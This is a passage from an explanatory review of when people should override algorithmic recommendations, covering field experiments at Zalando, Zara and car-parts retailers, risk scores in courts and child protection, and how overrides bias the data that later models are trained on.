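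A recognised data fault is another good reason to override. If the stock count is missing and the software has treated it as zero, the 98% reliability figure does not apply, because it describes orders based mostly on sound data. The manager should instead use the system's reliability for orders with that fault, which may be close to zero. She also knows the order is probably too large.

An override can also serve a goal that the system doesn't represent. Suppose the system balances waste against lost profit, and one shop is the only place in a village that sells infant formula. The recommended order may be right by the system's standard but still too small, because the profit figures omit the harm to families if the shop runs out. The manager should then use the chain's full losses in the calculation. This reason is easy to abuse, so the organisation has to accept the goal. McLaughlin and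 Spiess give the example of a hiring manager who prefers applicants he or she gets along with, even when they are less likely to be good at the job.

### Testing whether a person adds information

A person can be less accurate than a system and still know something useful that the system doesn't. Comparing their accuracy therefore doesn't settle whether the person's judgment is worth having. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, propose a more direct test:

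1. Pair up past cases whose recorded inputs are identical or nearly so.
2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the person's two judgments.
3. Work out how accurate the judgments are after the swaps, and repeat the process many times.
4. Compare the results with the accuracy of the real judgments.

If the person used only the recorded inputs, swapping their judgments between cases with identical inputs should not tend to make the judgments less accurate. If the real judgments are more accurate than nearly all of the swapped sets, the person must have used other information.

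Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the gut. A standard risk score rates these patients on nine recorded characteristics, but physicians decided whom to admit. Their decisions were right 55% of the time, judged by which patients later needed urgent treatment, died or came back. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and missed only slightly more of the patients who needed admission.

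The physicians nevertheless added information. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the physicians' decisions within each pair would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed errors in two, whereas chance alone would give a roughly even split. This is possibly because physicians can ask whether a patient takes blood thinners, which the score leaves out.

This is strong evidence that physicians had information the score lacked, but it doesn't show that they should override the score whenever they disagree with it. Their decisions mixed that information with a lot of noise or caution, and a better score might include some of what they knew. The test also needs closely matched cases, which are hard to find when a system has hundreds of inputs. Developers can instead pair cases with the same prediction, which tests whether the person adds anything to that particular model.

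The chain could run this version on the 20 orders a week that the manager writes before seeing the system's figures. Suppose the system forecasts demand of 40 sandwiches at each of two shops, she forecasts 45 and 30, and customers want 44 and 28. Her errors add up to 3 sandwiches, and swapping her forecasts between the shops would raise the total to 31. Her forecasts could fit one pair of shops by luck, but a few hundred pairs would give a clear answer.

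The test is harder to interpret when the person's action affects the outcome. Schechtman and colleagues applied it to advisers at Georgia State University, who chose from a list of 20 interventions, such as telling a student to correct a course schedule. For five interventions, the advisers' choices were related to students' later results in ways that the recorded data didn't explain. Their notes mentioned money troubles and personal circumstances, so the advisers may have used knowledge that wasn't in the data.

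But the same pattern could appear if an intervention helped whoever received it, even if the advisers chose students arbitrarily. Schechtman and colleagues proved that observational data alone can't show that experts target their actions well. The manager's practice orders avoid this problem as long as the chain doesn't send them.

### Overriding too much

Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to rely on an algorithm. *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* explains that some researchers use the term only when the algorithm is recognisably the best option, while others use it for any basic disapproval of an algorithm that might be better. Aversion is clearly a mistake only under the narrower definition.

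*Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* describes forecasting experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. People who had seen an algorithm make errors were less likely to choose it over a human forecaster, even in a task where the human forecasters made nearly twice as much error. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) cites Prahl and Van Swol's finding that a single visible error significantly reduced people's reliance on an algorithm's advice, while a similar error by a human adviser had little effect. One error is a poor reason to abandon a system that is right 90% of the time.

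People may also adopt a system and then override many of its recommendations. In the pricing experiment, many participants chose to use the algorithm, but when it recommended the low price of 1, they set a higher price between 32% and 43% of the time.

Newer meta-analyses suggest that aversion to AI is modest on average and depends heavily on the setting. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) pooled 440 effects from 76,142 people and found an average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations among consumers. It also concluded that resistance to AI is changing rapidly and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that people preferred AI when they thought it was more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. Otherwise they preferred humans, by about half a standard deviation.

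*Interaction Context is Key* (2025) pooled 32 experiments on ways to reduce aversion to algorithms and found an average effect of 0.23. These measures are useful if people reject good recommendations, but they could do harm after drift, when the manager should override more often.

Aversion is also hard to distinguish from ordinary error. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) counted every rejection of correct advice as algorithm aversion, and found rates of 45.1% in the general public and 44.4% at the US Military Academy at West Point. People don't know in advance which advice is correct, so even someone who followed the override rule perfectly would reject some correct advice. The rate of rejecting correct advice therefore means little without the rate of rejecting wrong advice.

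### Changing the wrong recommendations

Some people override recommendations often but fail to correct the worst errors. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people, many of them students at a technical university in Zurich, to predict how American students had ranked in a maths test. Each prediction came with a recommendation from either a statistical model or another person, and the two sources were almost equally accurate. Of the participants, 108 had to accept the recommendations and 184 could adjust them.

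The software filled in each recommendation in advance, so accepting it took no effort, but participants still changed 63% of them. Their changes made the predictions slightly worse, raising the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentile points (p = 0.04). Participants who could adjust the recommendations were nevertheless more confident in their predictions.

The participants also changed the recommendations with the largest errors less often and by smaller amounts. They changed 60% of recommendations that were at least 26 points off, compared with 64% of the others, and the changes averaged 9.6 points instead of 11.3. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the participants failed as an "emergency brake".

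That conclusion seems too strong for supervisors in general. The participants saw the same nine facts about each student as the model used, and never learned which predictions were right. A 26-point error probably came mostly from something that wasn't in the profile, such as illness on the day of the test, so nobody could have spotted it. The experiment is good evidence that letting people adjust recommendations helps little when they have no information of their own. It is much weaker evidence about a manager who gets extra information from shops by phone.

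Automation bias, by contrast, leads to too few overrides. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which incorrect advice from a supposed AI system affected how participants judged defendants. An organisation that only counts overrides can't tell which problem it has, because the same manager may change too many good orders and too few bad ones.

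### What it takes to beat both

A person and a system together can outperform the more accurate of the two only if the person can tell which cases to decide themselves and which to leave to the system. In the hotel-review experiment described earlier, people were right 55% of the time and the system 73%. If their errors were independent, a person who disagreed with the system would have been right only 31% of the time. In the bird experiment, people were more accurate than the system, and the pairs were more accurate still, so people must have recognised many of the photographs on which they needed help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

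The 2024 meta-analysis also found that the type of task matters. When people chose among fixed options, person-system pairs performed 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people created something, such as text or an image, pairs performed 0.19 standard deviations better, though that gain could be due to chance. Accepting or overriding a recommendation is a choice among options, so the first result is the relevant one here.

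In the 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This comparison is exploratory, because studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways, but it is consistent with the override rule. The manager should do better by concentrating on shops where she has local knowledge than by second-guessing forecasts everywhere.

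The experiments may also underestimate what people can learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had one session, about 30 trials, no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with feedback. Without feedback, participants had little chance to learn p or q, and so little basis for deciding when to override.

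| What participants received | Result against the better of person and system alone |
| --- | --- |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 |
| Explanations with feedback | +0.30 |
| No feedback, all studies | −0.17 |
| Feedback, all studies | +0.12 |

The loss for explanations without feedback is the only clear result in the table. The other three could plausibly be zero. Feedback is a promising remedy, but the evidence for it is still weak because the gain for explanations with feedback rests on just 24 effects. None of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so other differences between the studies may explain why those with feedback had better results.

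### Recommendations designed for people who override

Developers can change the recommendations instead of trying to change when people override them. McLaughlin and Spiess tested this with 1,083 people who made hiring decisions about 25 invented applicants. Participants saw the job each applicant wanted but not the applicant's personality type, while the algorithm had the type but not the job. All the engineering applicants were good, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. Either piece of information alone was enough to make the right decision 76% of the time.

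The obvious algorithm recommends hiring any personality type in which at least half of the applicants are good. A second algorithm uses only the applicants who are not engineers, on the assumption that people will hire engineers whatever it recommends. The two differ only on type E. Three of the five type-E applicants were good, but two of those three were engineers, so the second algorithm recommends against hiring the type. McLaughlin and Spiess also tested a variant of each algorithm that gave no recommendation for two of the five types.

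| Recommendations | Correct decisions | Recommendations overridden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 69.5% | – |
| Based on all applicants | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Based on all applicants, withheld for two types | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Based on non-engineers | 81.6% | 25.6% |
| Based on non-engineers, withheld for two types | 80.1% | 28.2% |

With the obvious algorithm, participants did about as well as if they had accepted every recommendation, because their good and bad overrides cancelled out. The algorithm based on non-engineers led to the best decisions, even though participants overrode it more often. It would have been right only 72% of the time on its own, but many of its errors concerned engineers, and participants were good at overriding those.

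The participants had unusually good conditions for this. They could see how many applicants of each kind were good, and the experimenters told them exactly how their algorithm worked, whereas a shop manager will rarely know so precisely what her system leaves out. Even with that explanation, 376 of the 961 people who received recommendations got at least one question about their algorithm wrong, and the benefits were clearer among those who got them all right.

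The design is also riskier with a person on the loop. In the experiment, nobody was hired or rejected until a participant decided. If the recommendations had taken effect by default and the supervisor had been away, the algorithm that gave the best results with people would have been right 72% of the time, compared with 76% for the obvious one. The chain should therefore not send deliberately low orders to shops near offices expecting the manager to raise them, because she may not open them on a busy evening.

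## What overrides have done in working organisations

Participants in laboratory experiments usually have little information that the system lacks, and little at stake. Managers in a working organisation may have years of experience and contacts who keep them informed, but they also have targets to meet and thousands of decisions to make. A few retailers have tested whether managers' overrides help by blocking some at random and comparing the results, which is the most direct way to find out.

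### Price overrides at Zalando

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments at Zalando, an online fashion retailer that sells in 25 countries. Zalando's managers are on the loop, because an algorithm's price takes effect unless a manager replaces it. At the time of the study, managers overrode about 7% of daily prices. Products with overridden prices accounted for about 15% of revenue but only 7% of profit.

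A price goes through four steps:

1. Each week, software forecasts how much of each product customers in each country would buy at 15 levels of discount.
2. An optimiser chooses a discount between 0% and 70%. It aims for the highest profit that meets a revenue target, within limits such as a maximum price change from one week to the next.
3. Category managers, who each look after one part of the range, see the result and can propose a larger discount. They can't raise a price.
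4. Pricing managers approve or reject these proposals in batches of up to thousands of products. They check only whether the overall level of discount suits the country.

So nobody reviews a single override on its merits.

There is good reason to expect overrides to help, because the forecast for a particular boot may rest on very little data. Most products sell little in any given week, and fashions change too fast for a long sales history to build up. A manager who follows men's outdoor clothing closely may also notice a trend before it appears in the sales figures. But the average category contains about 39,000 products, and managers save time by proposing the same discount for a product in every country. If the right discount for a coat is 30% in one country and 10% in another, a uniform discount is wrong in at least one of them.

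In the first experiment, the researchers limited the company's risk by blocking only overrides that seemed likely to do badly. For each override, they compared the predicted profit margin at the manager's price with that at the algorithm's price. They ranked the overrides by this difference and used the worse half in the experiment, which covered 32,897 products in 12 countries. For 15 days, they blocked the overrides on a random selection of these products without telling the category managers. They randomised whole groups of similar products, because a customer who finds one boot too expensive may buy another.

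The second experiment lasted 13 days and covered about 650,000 products in eight countries. This time the researchers blocked every override in the treatment group, whatever its predicted quality. The table shows how blocking changed the results for products that had overrides.

| Overrides blocked | Price | Sales | Revenue | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First experiment, worse half | +30% | −65% | −60% | +237% |
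| Second experiment, all | +14% | −39% | −38% | −13% (not significant) |
| Second experiment, worse half | +14% | −27% | −21% | +11% (not significant) |
| Second experiment, better half | +14% | −50% | −51% | −32% |

The better half of the overrides therefore made money for Zalando. The worse half lost a lot in the first experiment and may have lost a little in the second. Across Zalando's whole range, including products with no overrides, profit was 3.6% lower when all overrides were blocked, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

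Profit rose by 237% while revenue fell by 60%, so these products must have earned very little per euro of sales with the overrides in place, which makes the percentage gain less impressive. When the researchers split them again by predicted quality, one of the two groups would have made a loss. The worse half of overrides in the second experiment was the same kind of sample, but the gain from blocking them was only 11%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −9% to +30%. Managers were giving much deeper discounts during the first experiment, which may explain part of the difference between the two results.

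The −13% estimate for blocking all overrides is also uncertain. It comes from a method that adjusts for how products were selling beforehand. A simpler comparison in the appendix gives −30%, which is borderline significant.

Both experiments may also have been too short to show the full value of overrides. Category managers often cut a price because they expect to be left with too much stock. Blocking the cut raises the profit on each item sold that week but leaves more stock to sell later, perhaps at a deeper discount. A two-week comparison of daily profits would miss most of that loss. The study appeared as a discussion paper in March 2024 and does not seem to have been published in a journal since.

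### Guardrails on overrides

Zalando's forecasts can predict a higher profit from a manager's price than from the optimiser's, even though the optimiser uses the same forecasts to find the most profitable price. This is possible because the optimiser has to stay within guardrails, while managers can go beyond them. The guardrails are fixed limits that prevent sudden or drastic changes when a forecast is unreliable. Huelden and colleagues think this difference explains their results. When a manager wants a deep discount and the forecast also predicts a higher profit from it, two fairly independent judgments indicate that the limit is too tight for this product. When the forecast predicts a much lower profit, the manager has probably misjudged the price or applied one discount to countries that need different ones.

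They propose restricting overrides too, by blocking those with the worst predicted effect on profit. This needs little new software because the company already has the forecasts.

Suppose one of the chain's shops sells 40 bottles of water on a normal day, and the system forecasts 200 for the day of a local festival. A standing rule caps orders at three times the recent average, which limits this one to 120. A manager who has confirmed that the festival is going ahead raises the order to 200. The guardrail allows the change because the system's forecast predicts more profit at 200 than at 120. If she instead ordered 200 bottles for every shop because the week felt warm, the forecast would predict waste at nearly all of them, and the guardrail would block most of the changes.

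Drift is a serious problem for this method, because the method judges overrides using the forecast that they are supposed to correct. At the shop beside the closed office, the system still forecasts sales of 40 sandwiches. The shop has 15 on the shelf, so the system orders 25 more. The manager knows that the shop will sell only about 15, so she cancels the order. The guardrail calculates that her change will lose 25 sales and blocks it, even though it is the most valuable override of the evening. The Zalando experiments don't address this problem, since they tested the ranking over two short periods when the forecasts were apparently working normally.

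A milder guardrail would allow the manager's change if she recorded a fact that the system didn't have, such as the closure. This would protect somewhat less than blocking the change, because people can usually think of a reason. But she would have to find a fact about each shop, which would be hard to do for 300 shops and one warm week.

### Changing the decision or the forecast

Managers can also influence a system before it reaches a decision. *Setting optimal prices during a sales event steered by humans* (Gouttes, 2024) describes how Zalando changed the way its pricing managers do this. These managers answer for each country's financial targets, and they know about things missing from the data, such as a competitor's aggressive campaign or a football tournament. Originally, they entered the targets and the optimiser tried to meet them all at once across some 900,000 products. This was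 slow, and sometimes no set of prices could meet every target. In the newer design, each manager sets one number per country, which determines how much immediate revenue counts against long-term profit. The software then calculates each discount separately, and a chart shows the manager the expected financial result of each setting.

Gouttes gives no test of whether this raised profits, but two experiments on car parts allow a rough comparison of late and early intervention.

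Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020) studied a retailer whose software flagged slow-selling parts for removal from particular stores. The company's buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations. The buyers decided what happened to flagged parts, so they seem to have been in the loop. For 12 months, the retailer followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

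Despite the overall loss, overrides raised profitability by more than 23% for parts in their growth stage, when they are new to the market, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). Overrides lowered profitability for mature and declining parts, which made up most of the range. A new part has no sales history, but buyers can learn about it from suppliers. While a car is under warranty, dealers do the repairs and order parts directly from the manufacturers, so the manufacturers know which parts are failing well before other retailers see any demand. Buyers hear about these failures when they talk to the manufacturers.

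In the second experiment in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025), merchants could change the demand forecast, but an algorithm made the stocking decision. This arrangement raised profitability by 4.92% compared with full automation. It's closer to an on-the-loop design, because the algorithm could evidently use its own forecast when a merchant didn't change it. But merchants changed the forecasts for between 72% and 82% of products in the subgroups for which the paper's web appendix gives figures.

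The appendix also works out when an adjustment improves a forecast. Let ε be the error in the system's forecast and η the merchant's adjustment. The variance of the new error is

$$\operatorname{var}(\varepsilon+\eta) = \sigma_\varepsilon^2 + \sigma_\eta^2 + 2\operatorname{cov}(\varepsilon,\eta)$$

Adjusting adds variance of its own, $\sigma_\eta^2$, so it helps only if adjustments tend to go in the opposite direction to the errors, and strongly enough that

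$$\operatorname{cov}(\varepsilon,\eta) < -\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_\eta^2$$

For a single forecast that is 10 units too high, any cut of less than 20 units helps, and any increase or larger cut does harm. A merchant who knows something useful can therefore make forecasts worse by overreacting to it. In the experiment, $\sigma_\eta^2$ was 2,361 and the covariance was −2,065, so adjusting lowered the variance of the error by 1,768. The merchants seem to have known which products the forecast was wrong about, rather than simply correcting a forecast that was always too high or too low, since their average adjustment was only 0.32 units.

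There is a reasonable argument that people should adjust forecasts and leave decisions to the software. Stocking a store requires a forecast of demand and a calculation of what to stock given that demand. Gossip that a buyer hears from a supplier is useful for the forecast but not for the calculation. If the buyer uses it to change the forecast, the company benefits from both the gossip and the software's calculation, whereas overriding the final decision discards the calculation.

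However, other differences between the experiments could also explain the results. The first covered only parts that the software had flagged for removal, so every override kept a slow-selling part on the shelf. A buyer who was too cautious about removing parts could only lose money. In the second, merchants could raise or lower forecasts, and the range included many profitable parts. Both experiments may have taken place at the same company, since George Mason University reported that the researchers were planning further experiments with the first retailer. Even then, the software and the buyers could have improved between the two experiments.

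Product age doesn't explain the difference, because new parts made up only 3% of the products in the second experiment, and adjustments also raised profits on established parts with high margins. To isolate the effect of where merchants intervene, a retailer would have to randomly assign some merchants to edit forecasts and others to edit stocking decisions for the same set of products.

If the chain tried this, the manager would change the forecast for the shop beside the closed office from 40 to 15. The system would then subtract the 15 sandwiches on the shelf and order none. The next day it would repeat the calculation with a new shelf count. Her evening screen would need a box for the forecast as well as one for the order.

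### Zara's managers and unsold stock

Zara's managers are in the loop when they set clearance prices. Each week, software recommends the prices that should bring in the most revenue, and a manager for each country makes the final decision (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023, *Believing in Analytics*). In a 2008 pilot in two countries, the software raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Zara then introduced it elsewhere and expected managers to follow it willingly, because their bonuses depended on revenue.

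In the winter sale of 2010, managers accepted 61% of price recommendations in countries where Zara owned the shops, and 46% where a franchise did. When they disagreed, they usually chose a lower price. The median recommendation was to leave a price unchanged that week, while the median decision was to cut it by 20%.

The deviations resembled the managers' old method. Before the software arrived, they had cut a price if the stock would not sell out by the end of the sale at its current rate. They also liked to merge price groups so that they had fewer prices to set. With the software in place, each extra week the stock would take to sell out still made them about one percentage point more likely to reject a recommendation. But selling all the stock can bring in less money than selling part of it at a higher price. A shop that sells 60 of its 100 coats at €50 takes €3,000, but if it has to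 charge €25 to sell all 100, it takes €2,500.

Zara first tried to change this by showing managers the measure the software was maximising, which is clearance revenue as a share of the initial stock's value at full price. This made no clear difference. A year later, Zara also showed managers their own figure for the same week of the previous year's sale, which gave them something to compare the current figure with. Acceptance in franchise countries then rose by about 9.5 percentage points compared with the other countries.

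Acceptance rose most, by 15 points, among the franchise managers who had accepted the fewest recommendations, and fell by 5 among those who had accepted the most. Some of that pattern may be regression to the mean, since people with unusually high or low scores tend to score closer to average the next time. The average increase is harder to explain that way, but the comparison wasn't randomised. Zara made the change everywhere at once, and managers in the other countries had helped to design it.

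The study measures how often managers followed the software, but its evidence that deviating lost money is less direct. That evidence comes mainly from the 2008 pilot and from a comparison of 2010 with 2013, when acceptance and revenue were both generally higher, though other things also changed in those three years.

Habit may affect stock orders too. In *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment, store managers repeatedly postponed orders that the system recommended and rushed to order when it recommended nothing. A manager used to ordering on Mondays, for example, may keep doing so whatever the system recommends.

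### Courts, child protection and college advising

In public services, software mostly advises a person who has to decide every case, so that person is in the loop. Studies of these services are useful evidence about what people add to a system, but not about whether they would notice a bad decision that was about to take effect automatically.

American judges often see a risk score before they decide whether to release a defendant until trial. The score predicts whether the person will miss a court date or be arrested again. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on risk scores and conclude that the scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, partly because judges often override them. The review found little evidence on when those overrides help.

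Judges' overrides of risk scores are difficult to evaluate because a defendant in jail can't miss a court date. If a judge detains someone with a low score, nobody finds out whether the score was right. Judges may also have aims besides prediction, such as deterrence, so a decision that contradicts the score isn't necessarily a mistake. The scores are also fallible. In studies covered by an earlier review of six pretrial tools, the tools scored a defendant who later got into trouble higher than one who didn't between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A judge may notice something important that the tool leaves out, such as a gang tattoo, but may also be swayed by a defendant's manner or by tiredness.

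The evidence from child protection is much more encouraging. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial with 4,681 reports of possible abuse or neglect in one US county. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For a random set of families, the teams could choose to consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years. They did so in at least 73% of these cases.

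When a score was available to the teams, the children later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The teams investigated more children who were being harmed and fewer who were in better health, but they did not investigate more families overall or more of those with high scores.

The teams' notes suggest how this happened. The score summarised a family's past records, which workers could already look up but had only a few minutes to search. When they had the score, they talked more about what it left out, such as who was living in the home and what had changed since the last report. Grimon and Mills also point out that a family at high risk will not necessarily benefit much from a visit. If a family has a long history and the new report adds nothing to it, another investigation may achieve little. A sudden change in a family with a moderate score may be a better reason to investigate.

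The trial compared workers with and without the score, so it shows that the score helped workers but doesn't test whether they did better than the score alone. For legal and practical reasons, the algorithm could not decide any group of cases by itself. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if it had, and concluded that workers with the score probably did better. This is plausible and fits the experience in Allegheny County, where call workers disregarded many miscalculated scores, but it is weaker evidence than the fall in injuries.

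The college advisers at Georgia State University had even more freedom. Software alerted them to students at risk of failing, but they chose how to respond. Schechtman and colleagues estimate that about two-thirds of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on knowledge that the software lacked. This is probably an overestimate, because it seems to include every use of the five kinds of intervention that passed the study's statistical test.

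In a randomised trial, the programme's students had grades 0.16 points higher on average after four years than students with ordinary advisers. But the programme combined alerts with regular reviews and intensive advice, so the trial can't show how much the advisers' judgment contributed. Eleven institutions tried the programme, and only Georgia State had significant positive results. The software alone was evidently not enough, but the other ten institutions had advisers too.

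### When overrides helped

Overrides are most consistently useful when people have information the software lacks. Buyers did better than the software on new parts because suppliers told them things, and the social workers had a fresh report about each child. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* describes a third study of car parts, in which managers likewise improved stocking decisions when a product was new or its demand was volatile. In the category studied, though, they overrode 48% of all recommendations. The researchers judged that 38% of all decisions, or about four in five overrides, were overrides that probably should not have happened.

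Overrides also worked best on the products that earned the most. In the 2025 experiment, Kesavan and colleagues ranked 17,476 products by their gross margin in the previous year. Merchants' adjustments clearly raised profits only for the top 30%. They made no clear difference in the middle, and clearly lowered profits for products between 20% and 40% from the bottom. If merchants had adjusted only the top 30%, the company's gain would have been about 7% larger. Merchants may have taken more care over products that earned more. The 30% cut-off was chosen after seeing the results, so it might be different at another company, but that company could rank its own products in advance in the same way.

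For established products in that experiment, the merchants' adjustments raised profits but hardly changed the average squared error of the forecasts. The adjustments seem to have reduced errors on high-margin products, where an error costs more, and increased them on low-margin ones. A company that judged its merchants only by average forecast error would have concluded that they added nothing on established products.

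Overrides did harm when the people making them had different goals from the organisation. Zara's managers, for example, wanted to clear the shelves. In a study described in FM magazine, when managers overrode the software, they told it to stock less 7% of the time for company-owned stores and 37% of the time for independent stores. Managers reported that the independent owners seemed more careful with cash and saw the software as a sales ploy, and the managers tended to give them what they wanted. These overrides tended to remove parts that would probably have sold.

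All of these studies measured overrides while the systems were working more or less as intended, so none of them shows how valuable a supervisor is when a system fails badly. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention an algorithm that priced a textbook at $23 million, and another fault that priced thousands of products at one penny and cost some small sellers up to £100,000. One timely override would have saved more money than a great many poor ones lose. A retailer that tested its supervisors for two ordinary weeks could therefore conclude that they were worthless, remove them, and have none when a serious failure occurred.

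## How overrides change the data the system learns from

A retailer that removed its supervisors would also change what its system learns. Each evening's orders limit what each shop can sell, the tills record the sales, and developers train later versions of the system on those records. When the manager overrides an order, she can also affect the sales that are recorded. If developers don't allow for that, they can train the system on her mistakes, or on records that don't show the system's mistakes because she corrected them.

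### Products the system never tries

Some forecasting errors show up in the records, but others don't. If the system orders too much goat's cheese for a shop, the excess shows up in the waste figures. But if it wrongly forecasts that nobody there will buy goat's cheese, it orders none, the shop sells none, and the sales records match the forecast.

*Human-Algorithm Interaction Biases in the Big Data Cycle* (Nasraoui and Shafto, 2016) describes the same asymmetry in consumer recommenders. A system that shows only items it predicts a user will like can learn that a shown item was a bad choice, but not that a hidden item was a good one. The paper calls the hidden items a blind spot. *Evolution and impact of bias in human and machine learning algorithm interaction* (Sun, Nasraoui and Shafto, 2020) simulates the loop and measures the share of relevant items that the model rated less than 50% likely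 to be relevant. The share was 4% in one simulation and 75% in a similar one that used real ratings, so the size of the blind spot seems to depend heavily on the data.

An override can produce data that the system's own recommendations would not. If the manager orders ten goat's cheeses against the forecast, the system gets its first evidence about demand for them, even if the shop throws eight away.

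### When only some orders have outcomes

An override also leaves a gap in the data, because nobody sees how the original order would have done. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, a term from *The Selective Labels Problem*, which uses the bail decisions discussed earlier as an example. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls meeting the problem while advising a company that made small loans. He could check the loans that staff had approved and the AI system would have refused, because the company had repayment records for them. The company had no such records for loans that staff had refused and the system would have approved.

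When a manager overrides a stock order, sales sometimes show whether the original order was right. If she raises an order from 20 to 30 and the shop sells 26, the original would have run short. If she cuts an order from 30 to 20 and the shop sells 16, the original would have left 14 unsold. But if she cuts it to 20 and the shop sells all 20, the sales records don't show any further demand, so it's unclear whether the original was right. Price overrides leave more unknown, since sales at a 30% discount don't show what would have sold at full price.

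For simplicity, we assume the chain never learns how an overridden order would have turned out. The first row below is the evening described earlier, when the manager overrode 120 of the 200 wrong orders and 30 right ones. In the second, a different manager trims 1,000 orders out of habit. The third is a Friday when 400 lunch orders are too large and the manager overrides them all.

| Evening | Overrides | True reliability | Reliability of orders that stood | Reliability if every override counts as a system error |
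| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Informed manager | 150 | 98% | 99.2% | 97.7% |
| Habitual trimming | 1,000 | 98% | 98.0% | 88.2% |
| Informed manager, after drift | 400 | 94% | 97.9% | 94.0% |

A good supervisor makes the system look better than it is, because she removes its errors from the orders that developers can check. In the third row she hides the drift almost completely, so the developers may not notice it until she is away. Counting every override as an error would reveal the drift, but it would also make the system look very inaccurate under the manager who trims orders by habit.

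Without further assumptions, the chain can only put limits on true reliability. On the first evening, reliability is 97.7% if all 150 overridden orders were wrong and 99.2% if all were right. Under habitual trimming, the range is wider, from 88.2% to 98.2%, because more orders are overridden.

D'Amour explains a more general result by Ben-Michael and colleagues. Suppose a lender randomly assigns applications to staff with AI advice or staff without it. On average, both groups receive the same share of people who would default, so if one group approves ten fewer of them, it must have refused ten more. The lender can therefore work out which group decides better, despite the missing outcomes. It still can't judge the AI system alone this way, because the system would approve some people whom both groups refused. However, data from the two groups together give narrower limits on the system's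 performance than data from either group.

Differences between supervisors can help too. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) treats the assignment of cases to people with different standards as a natural experiment. If two managers alternate evenings and one overrides much less, that manager will leave some orders unchanged that the other would have overridden. The comparison works only if their evenings are otherwise similar.

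### Why more data doesn't remove the bias

Schmit and Riquelme (2018), in *Human Interaction with Recommendation Systems*, proved that ignoring the loop can leave a recommender wrong however much data it collects. In their model, a user's experience of an item is

$$V = Q + \theta + \varepsilon$$

where Q is the item's quality, θ is a private liking that the user knows about and the system doesn't, and ε is chance. The user picks the item with the highest sum of the system's score and θ, then reports V as a rating.

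Suppose ten films are fairly similar in quality, and each viewer has a 10% chance of especially liking any one of them, which adds a point to their rating. The top-ranked film attracts the 10% who especially like it and the 35% who especially like none of the ten. Only 22% of its viewers therefore add the extra point, so its average rating is its quality plus 0.22. Every other film attracts only people who especially like it, so its average is its quality plus 1. If the top-ranked film is the best, with a quality of 3.5, and the next best has a quality of 3.0, their averages approach 3.72 and 4.0, so the worse film has the higher average.

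If the system then promotes the worse film, that film attracts lukewarm viewers and its average falls too. The ranking never settles on the right order. Schmit and Riquelme proved that regret then grows in proportion to the number of users, as long as the two best items are close enough in quality (within 0.78 points in this example). Upper confidence bound methods have the same flaw when they rely on average ratings, because trying an item more often doesn't correct biased ratings.

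One remedy is to assign some items at random. Another is to ask viewers "How does this item compare to your expectation?", since they already expect to enjoy items that suit their particular tastes. This question doesn't help a service that learns from clicks or viewing time. If the answers are unbiased, simple averages are enough, because people with different tastes try different items without encouragement.

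The bias can be severe. Schmit and Riquelme trained matrix factorisation models in a simulation with 2,000 users and 500 items. The model trained on randomly assigned items gave the best recommendations, while the one trained on choices users made with perfect recommendations did barely better than no recommendations at all. The set-up is artificial, since its users consider every item and take the scores at face value, but it shows that accurate recommendations can produce poor training data.

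For stock orders, the manager's local knowledge corresponds to θ. Suppose she leaves large water orders unchanged only when she knows of a festival nearby, and cuts the rest. The records will show that large water orders sell out, and a model with no data on festivals may learn to send more of them. More years of these records would increase the model's confidence without correcting the error.

### Four ways to learn from an override

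Developers can ignore overrides and train only on sales. This is reasonable when sales reflect demand, but not when a manager has cut an order and the product has sold out. Discarding the overridden orders as abnormal does more harm, because it removes many of the cases in which the system was wrong, and the manager then has to make the same corrections every week.

A second option is to treat her final orders as correct and train the system to reproduce them. On the first evening in the table, her 150 changes produced 100 right orders and 50 wrong ones, which is still an improvement because only 30 of the originals were right. The orders she left alone are more dangerous. If developers count them as approved, 80 wrong orders enter the training data as correct answers, although she never opened most of them. The next version then repeats the errors she missed through complacency, and when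 she misses them again, they are again counted as approved.

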